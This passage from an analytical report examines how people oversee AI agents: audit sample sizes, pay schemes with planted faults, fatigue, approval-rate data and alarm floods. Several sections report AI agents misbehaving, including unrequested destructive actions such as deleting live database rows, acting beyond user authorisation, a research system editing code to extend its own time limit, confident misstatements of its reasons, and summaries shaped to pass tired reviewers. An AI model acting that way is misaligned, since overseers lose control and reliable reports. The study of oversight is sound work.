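The best timing also depends on what effort achieves. Ball (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, finds that random inspections are best when effort mainly delays breakdowns, and periodic ones when it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. Overseers of agents mostly work to prevent breakdowns, which favours random audits. However, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that predictable inspections achieve the most compliance when an agent can report its own lapses. The inspector suspends these inspections while the agent admits to a problem.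 So an employer who relies on overseers to say when they have fallen behind has some reason to announce audits in advance.

Audits also measure how many faults get through. If the fault rate among approved actions is p, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

An auditor who finds no faults in about 3,000 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.1%. The table also shows how many cases the auditor needs after finding one or two faults, and how long a clean audit takes at three minutes a case.

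| Upper 95% bound on the fault rate | Cases if no faults found | Cases if one found | Cases if two found | Hours if no faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 150 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 1,500 |

These are minimum figures. An auditor who recognises only 80% of faults needs 3,750 cases instead of 3,000. A process that meets the bound can also fail the test. If its true fault rate is 0.05%, half the bound, the chance that all 3,000 cases are sound is only about 22%. The auditor should fix the sample size beforehand, because someone who starts again after every fault will eventually get a clean run from any process.

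Random checks can sample some cases more often than others. To estimate an overall error rate on a limited budget, Yin and colleagues sample each case with probability proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. If one class of payments is 100 times as likely to be wrong as another, an auditor following this rule would check payments in that class 10 times as often, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

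Random audits are of little use for the rarest failures. The leak of customer data from the earlier list of unexamined failures was worth inspecting for if it happened more than once in 20,000 actions. An auditor would have to check about 60,000 actions, or 3,000 hours of work, and find no leaks to show that the rate is lower than that. The overseer's employer could find out much sooner whether she recognises a leak by planting 100 of them, but that wouldn't measure how often real leaks happen.

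### Paying someone to check a reliable AI

A firm can pay an overseer for being right to encourage her to check more carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm facing this problem may reasonably delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

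Yin and colleagues derive a general form of the result. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A worker puts effort e, between 0 and 1, into a case, and the more effort she puts in, the more likely she is to correct a mistake. If she puts in none, she passes on the AI's answer, which is right with probability 1 − p. Her employer sees whether the final answer is right but not how hard she worked.

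To illustrate with their simplest formulas, suppose that an overseer working at full effort takes six minutes a case and catches every fault. At 60% effort, she catches 60% of faults and takes 36% as long, about two minutes. If her employer pays a fixed reward for each correct decision, she will put in 60% effort only if the reward is worth 7.2/p minutes of her time, where p is the probability that the AI is wrong. That is 72 minutes' pay when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 12 hours' pay at 1% and 120 hours' pay at 0.1%. She collects the reward on almost every case, since nearly all would have been right without her.

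The payments grow so large because the employer can't fine the overseer for a mistake. The employer can only withhold a reward, which must be big enough for losing it to matter. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate rules, including random spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy, don't solve the problem if pay depends only on whether answers are right. The required payment may grow more slowly than 1/p, but it still grows without limit. Random audits of real cases have the same weakness when used as an incentive, because they rarely find a fault when there are few to find.

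The paper's solution is to plant faults and pay the worker a bonus for each one she corrects. Her gain from effort then depends on how often her employer plants faults, not on how often the AI fails. In the same example, if 5% of cases contain planted faults, a bonus of 2.4 hours' pay per catch is enough to induce 60% effort. The bonus averages about 4.3 minutes' pay per case, however reliable the AI is.

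A bonus for each real fault caught would have the same average cost, because the employer pays it only when there is a fault. Yin and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't cover this scheme, since the pay also depends on whether the AI was wrong. But at a fault rate of 0.1%, the bonus would have to be 120 hours' pay, and the overseer would earn one about every 1,700 cases. An overseer who needs a steady income might not want this arrangement, and one who could influence the agents might be tempted to let them make mistakes. Either bonus also needs a charge for false blocks, because otherwise the overseer could collect it by blocking everything.

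There is little evidence from real workers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that money improves performance in traditional jobs, but that its effect on people working with AI remains largely unexplored. Yin and colleagues use real survey and protein data in their experiments, but they assume how workers respond to pay. Employers can also make checking easier, as Cachon recommends in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. That lowers λ, so the overseer examines more for the same pay.

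### Whether anyone notices her work

Overseers may also care about recognition, and they can't get it from a manager who isn't paying attention. Halac and Prat (2016), in *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, model a manager who can recognise good work only while she understands what the worker does. Her understanding can lapse at any time, and restoring it takes effort. The worker can't see whether it has lapsed. He chooses his effort in proportion to how likely he thinks it is that she is paying attention, how often an attentive manager would recognise good work, and how much he values the recognition.

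As time passes without recognition, the worker becomes more doubtful that his manager is attentive and works less. Suppose he is 90% sure that she is attentive, and that an attentive manager would recognise his current level of effort about once a month. After two months of silence at that level, he should be only about 55% sure. The manager at first responds by investing more in attention, but not enough to stop the decline. She eventually invests less because he is doing so little work for her to recognise.

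This decline doesn't happen if the manager mainly recognises bad work. A hard-working person then expects silence, so his effort stays constant once she has begun to invest in attention. An overseer whose employer notices only her catches is worse off, especially if faults are rare. Planted faults may help because they give her regular feedback on misses as well as catches, which shows that someone is keeping track.

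Inattentive managers don't always get less effort. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, simulate a manager who is penalised for attention, measured as mutual information. When the manager paid little attention to effort, the simulated workers worked harder for almost no extra pay. The workers were programs trained to maximise their own rewards, so the result is a reason for caution about Halac and Prat's prediction rather than evidence about people.

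### When the overseer bears more of the loss

An employer can also hold the overseer responsible for more of the harm. The table shows how changing the losses she bears affects what she does with 1,000 actions, at a fault rate of 1% and λ = 5.

| Her loss from a missed fault | Her loss from a false block | Faults caught (of 10) | Sound actions blocked (of 990) | Hours of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
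| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 6.8 | 30 | 84 |
| 30 | 1 | 9.6 | 43 | 137 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.0 | 45 | 149 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 342 | 21 |

She starts to look once a missed fault costs her about 15 hours. If a fault really does 30 hours of damage, making her bear all of it cuts the total loss, including her attention, from 300 hours to about 193. (An overseer with a fixed capacity can do this only by taking attention from her other work.)

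The last row shows the danger of holding her responsible for missed faults but not for the delays she causes other people. She catches eight of the ten faults, which would please an employer who looked only at missed faults, but she also blocks about a third of all sound work. She spends little time on checking, because blocking a doubtful case takes less effort than reading it properly.

In the first four rows, false blocks level off at about 45 because the model assumes that the overseer can always become more certain by studying a case longer. If she lacks the skill to do that, then once she loses more than 99 hours for each missed fault, her best choice is to block all 1,000 actions, including the 990 sound ones. If the real damage from a fault is 50 hours, blocking everything wastes 990 hours to prevent 500 hours of damage.

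## Judging an oversight post from its records

To judge whether an overseer is doing her job, an employer often starts with the share of actions she approves, because it is easy to count. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and both posts promote auto mode, an automatic check that replaces most of the requests.

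Between the two posts, the share of requests that users rejected fell from 7% to 3%. This may be because users read less carefully, the agent made fewer mistakes, or the posts cover different users, and we can't determine which from the approval rate.

### One approval rate, several overseers

Suppose three overseers each handle 1,000 actions that include 30 faults, and each blocks 30 actions. The first blocks exactly the 30 faults, the second blocks 15 faults and 15 sound actions, and the third blocks at random and stops about one fault. All three approve 97% of actions. In the running example (L = 10, c = 1, λ = 5), the best plan for an overseer whose agent has a fault rate of 1% is to approve everything.

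The quickest way to tell the three overseers apart is to have someone carefully reread the 30 blocked actions and count the faults, which will number 30, 15 or about one. Rereading 100 approved actions takes more work and is less conclusive, because even for the overseer who missed half the faults, there is about a one in five chance that the sample contains none. An employer still has to reread some approvals to learn which faults an overseer misses, since the blocked actions show only whether she can recognise some faults.

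### Four checks

An overseer who ignores cases by choice responds to higher stakes, and a tired one recovers with rest. One who lacks the skill doesn't respond to higher stakes or recover with rest. The table lists the signs each should leave in the records.

| Check | Ignores by choice | Exhausted | Cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does time per case rise with the stakes? | Yes | More early in the shift than late | Perhaps, but she catches no more faults |
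| Does she catch a smaller share of faults late in the shift? | No | Yes, until she rests | No, the share is low all day |
| What does a careful second reader find among her approvals? | Mostly faults that were unlikely or did little harm | Faults that she catches when fresh | The same kind of fault repeatedly, even in cases she read for a long time |
| Does she open cases that raised no alert? | Only where a look seems worthwhile | Less as the shift goes on | Perhaps, but she finds nothing |

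In the running example, an overseer whose agent has a fault rate of 5% spends about 7 minutes on the average action and catches 52% of faults. If a missed fault did twice the damage, she should spend about 18 minutes and catch 95%. If she spends more time like this but doesn't catch more faults, she probably lacks the skill. The designer should compare cases of similar length, since important changes are often longer and so take more time to read. If she spends no more time when the stakes are higher, that doesn't prove she is careless, because at a fault rate of 0.1% she does best to approve actions without reading them, whether a missed fault loses her 10 hours or 20.

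Counting catches by the hour can also mislead. An overseer who takes the riskiest cases first will catch fewer faults in the afternoon because there are fewer to catch. The designer needs to know what share of faults the overseer catches, which requires planted faults or a second reader. Distinguishing a share of 60% in the first half of a shift from 40% in the second requires roughly 100 known faults in each half, so the designer will usually have to combine many shifts.

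The second reader should have more time than the overseer had and shouldn't know what she decided. He should also know things she doesn't, because a colleague with the same training may overlook the same faults. A few misses are no reason for alarm, since even an overseer following the best plan in the example misses 24 faults in 50. It matters more which faults she missed and when.

If the log shows that an overseer never opens cases that raised no alert, she may still be right to skip them, but someone else then has to open a sample of them.

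*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes similar checks, which look for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, overseers who disagree with the agent less and less, and overseers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Falling disagreement is ambiguous, because a better agent would produce it too. The paper also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever their employer measures. An overseer who knows that her review time is measured can leave a case open while she does something else.

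Interviews can show what an overseer thought she was doing, and are best held before she sees the log. The interviewer can ask which cases she skips, how often she thinks they are wrong, and what would make her look at them. If she skips cases by choice, she can probably answer, and an audit can test her answers. If she was exhausted, she may be surprised to learn that she approved a case at all. If she lacks the skill to judge a case, she may still explain her decision fluently, and it may take a specialist to see that the explanation is wrong.

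### How developers check an agent's work

Researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them Microsoft employees, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most never deliberately followed an agent's reasoning while it worked. They set limits beforehand, drew up plans with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards. The researchers suspect that live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

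The developers relied on shortcuts in their reviews. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One looked at the plan and the final result and didn't care what happened in between. Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one said that if the tests were guaranteed to be good enough, nobody would need to look at the code. They skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd.

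These three shortcuts look like chosen inattention. One developer pointed out that test results are quicker to read than code, and scrutiny varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Whether the shortcuts are sensible depends on facts that a designer can check. The designer can compare a sample of plans with the record of what the agents did to see whether the plans are reliable. This seems worthwhile, since one developer estimated that an agent is wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and sounds very confident when it is wrong. The designer can also check the tests by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether the tests fail.

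The developers also tended to trust agents in areas they didn't know well, where they lacked the skill to check the work. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". A log of that review would show plenty of time spent and every file opened, but only a second reader who knew Go could judge whether the review was any good. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

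Some developers also found the agents' code harder to read because they hadn't written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Reviews can therefore take longer because the code is harder to read, even if the stakes haven't changed.

The study shows which checks developers say they use, but it doesn't count the faults that these shortcuts let through. Measuring what the checks miss is harder and requires other records.

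### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic did measure misses in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if the tester approved it. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

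Exhaustion could explain that decline, but so could a tester's growing trust in the requests, even if she never tires. Suppose she initially believes that 5% of requests are dangerous, about as firmly as if she had seen one dangerous request in twenty. After 17 harmless requests in a row, her estimate is below 2.8%, the attention threshold in the running example, so she does best to stop reading. After 50, it is 1.4%. A break would help separate the two explanations, because afterwards a tired tester would catch more dangerous requests than before, but a trusting one would not. Testers who approve quickly also get through more requests, so some of the late results may come from people who read little from the start.

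The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. The theory predicts that people with little at stake will read little. The 13.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about a developer guarding a database her company depends on.

The most informative figure in the post may be one about plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Chosen inattention would produce such a difference. One plan shapes many later actions, and changing it before work starts wastes little, so users have good reason to concentrate on plans. (They may also reject a plan because they have thought of something they want more, so 39% isn't a fault rate.)

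Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Of the auto mode sessions, 2.4% did. But the two groups may have involved different work, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

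The log of permission requests is incomplete as well. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. The 97% excludes all actions that ran this way. These settings are better evidence than quick approvals that a user chose not to pay attention, because a user has to write a rule deliberately.

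According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Experienced users may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may have grown used to it. In Anthropic's customer testimonial *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when he needs to, while still reviewing by hand any work that touches other teams. He gives more attention to work with higher stakes, but this is the account of one satisfied customer.

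A count of blocks is no better a measure of oversight than a count of approvals. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, another customer, auto mode blocks an action in about 10% of sessions, and takes this as evidence that the check is effective. Whether the figure shows this depends on how many of the blocked actions were faults.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's own usage data, reports that more than 10% of users of the company's agent Codex manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The median researcher at OpenAI generated over 50 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. If reading all of it took ten minutes a day in November, it would have taken more than eight hours a day in June. Much of that output may not need reading, but the overseer must be reading a far smaller share of it than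 before. These figures measure how much people delegate, but they don't show which output the overseer reads or whether she chooses it well.

People who oversee several agents also need a way to sort the agents' requests. Wang and colleagues mention an internal study at Anthropic that describes employees handling competing requests from agents and building tools to triage them. Such a tool may keep low-ranked requests from reaching a person, so an investigator needs the tool's log as well as the overseer's.

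### Overseers who cannot act in time

An attentive, rested and skilled overseer may still let faults through because her post gives her no real chance to stop them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only if she knows what the system can do, sees enough of what it is doing, and has real control over it. A pause button, for example, is of little use to an overseer who can't tell what the system has done.

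Passi and Singh did their fieldwork with a team in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The team reviews the agents' outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching them continuously. Sometimes an agent seemed to have finished a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A second reader who sees only the final result could make the same mistake as the overseer. Passi and Singh also recall an earlier case, in which an automated research system from the company Sakana AI hit a time limit on its experiments. It tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

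An investigator can find out whether an overseer could have acted by comparing when a fault first became visible to her with when it became irreversible. If she normally takes up to an hour to open a case and the agent can delete the data within a minute, paying closer attention wouldn't have saved it. Blaming her would make her what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs responsibility for a failure that others shaped. They want builders to make agents' work easier to inspect and steer, and they want the organisations that deploy agents to give overseers enough time, training and authority. They also recommend independent incident reviews with access to the relevant records.

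Overseers may also lose skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires, because people get less practice at the work and lose track of what is going on. In the records, the share of faults caught would fall over months, even at the start of a shift. Growing trust in the agent would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, an employer can give the overseer a set of cases and tell her that many contain faults. If she has only become more trusting, she should do as well as before. Some of the paper's evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so the size of the effect among people who oversee agents is uncertain.

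The paper adds that poor oversight could lead to worse oversight later. If developers train agents on approvals, a tired overseer's approval counts as a success, and agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper suggests tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires.

Its remedy is "cognitive scaffolding", or support for the overseer's thinking from both agent developers and the organisations that use the agents. Developers would slow her down at important moments, for instance by asking what evidence would change her mind, and would group related actions so she can judge them together. Organisations would provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would also choose overseers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving the agent's work.

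One of the proposals, that the overseer write down her own judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation, would also improve the records. A later reader could tell whether she missed the fault or recognised it and let the agent change her mind. But this takes effort in every case, so it makes most sense where examining a case is most useful.

### Repeated warnings and alarm floods

Doctors faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. Clinical software warns them about risks such as drug interactions, and they often override the warnings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes tracking how acceptance changes with fatigue, and cites a study from this field on workload, complex work and repeated alerts (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017).

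Repeated alerts need separate treatment because overriding them is often sensible. A doctor who has already considered a warning about a patient learns nothing from seeing it again. Suppose she accepts 30% of new alerts and 5% of repeats. If repeats grow from a fifth of her alerts to three fifths, her overall acceptance falls from 25% to 15%, though she is just as attentive. An investigator should look at new alerts alone and compare busy days with quiet ones. If she accepts a smaller share of them on busy days, and the alerts are equally good, she is short of attention. Repeated requests need the same separate treatment when an agent keeps asking permission for a command that its overseer has already refused.

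In a process plant's control room, the number of alarms can make the other checks irrelevant. In July 1994, an explosion damaged a refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the eleven minutes before it, two operators received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. Nobody could have read and understood alarms at that rate, though a log of those minutes could easily make the operators look careless or exhausted. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut, so even an operator with time to look would have had wrong information.

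An investigator should therefore begin by dividing the time an overseer had by the number of cases she received. If the result is far less than a careful look takes, the records are much better evidence about the post than about her. Earlier records also help. The plant at Milford Haven had been unstable for hours, and the operators' decisions when alarms were less frequent would be better evidence of their judgement than those from the last eleven minutes.

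### Faults that nobody found

All these checks depend on someone eventually recognising the fault. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A larger sample collected the same way would narrow that range but would still exclude actions that nobody recognised as faults, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it.

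There is a way to estimate what two readers both missed, which ecologists use to count animals they can't see. If one reader finds A faults, another finds B, and M faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\frac{A\times B}{M}$$

This assumes that the readers work independently and that no fault is harder to find than another. Anthropic's experiment with testers shows how much these assumptions matter, because the number of dangerous commands is known. The testers caught 143 and auto mode blocked 937, including 137 that both caught. The formula gives a total of 978, which implies that both missed 35. There were actually 1,053 dangerous commands, and both missed 110.

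The estimate is too low because the commands that got past auto mode were also harder for people to catch. Testers caught 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. A designer who uses this method should treat the result as a minimum and choose second readers who work differently from the first, for example by running the code instead of reading it. Kinds of fault that neither reader can recognise don't affect the estimate, however common they are.
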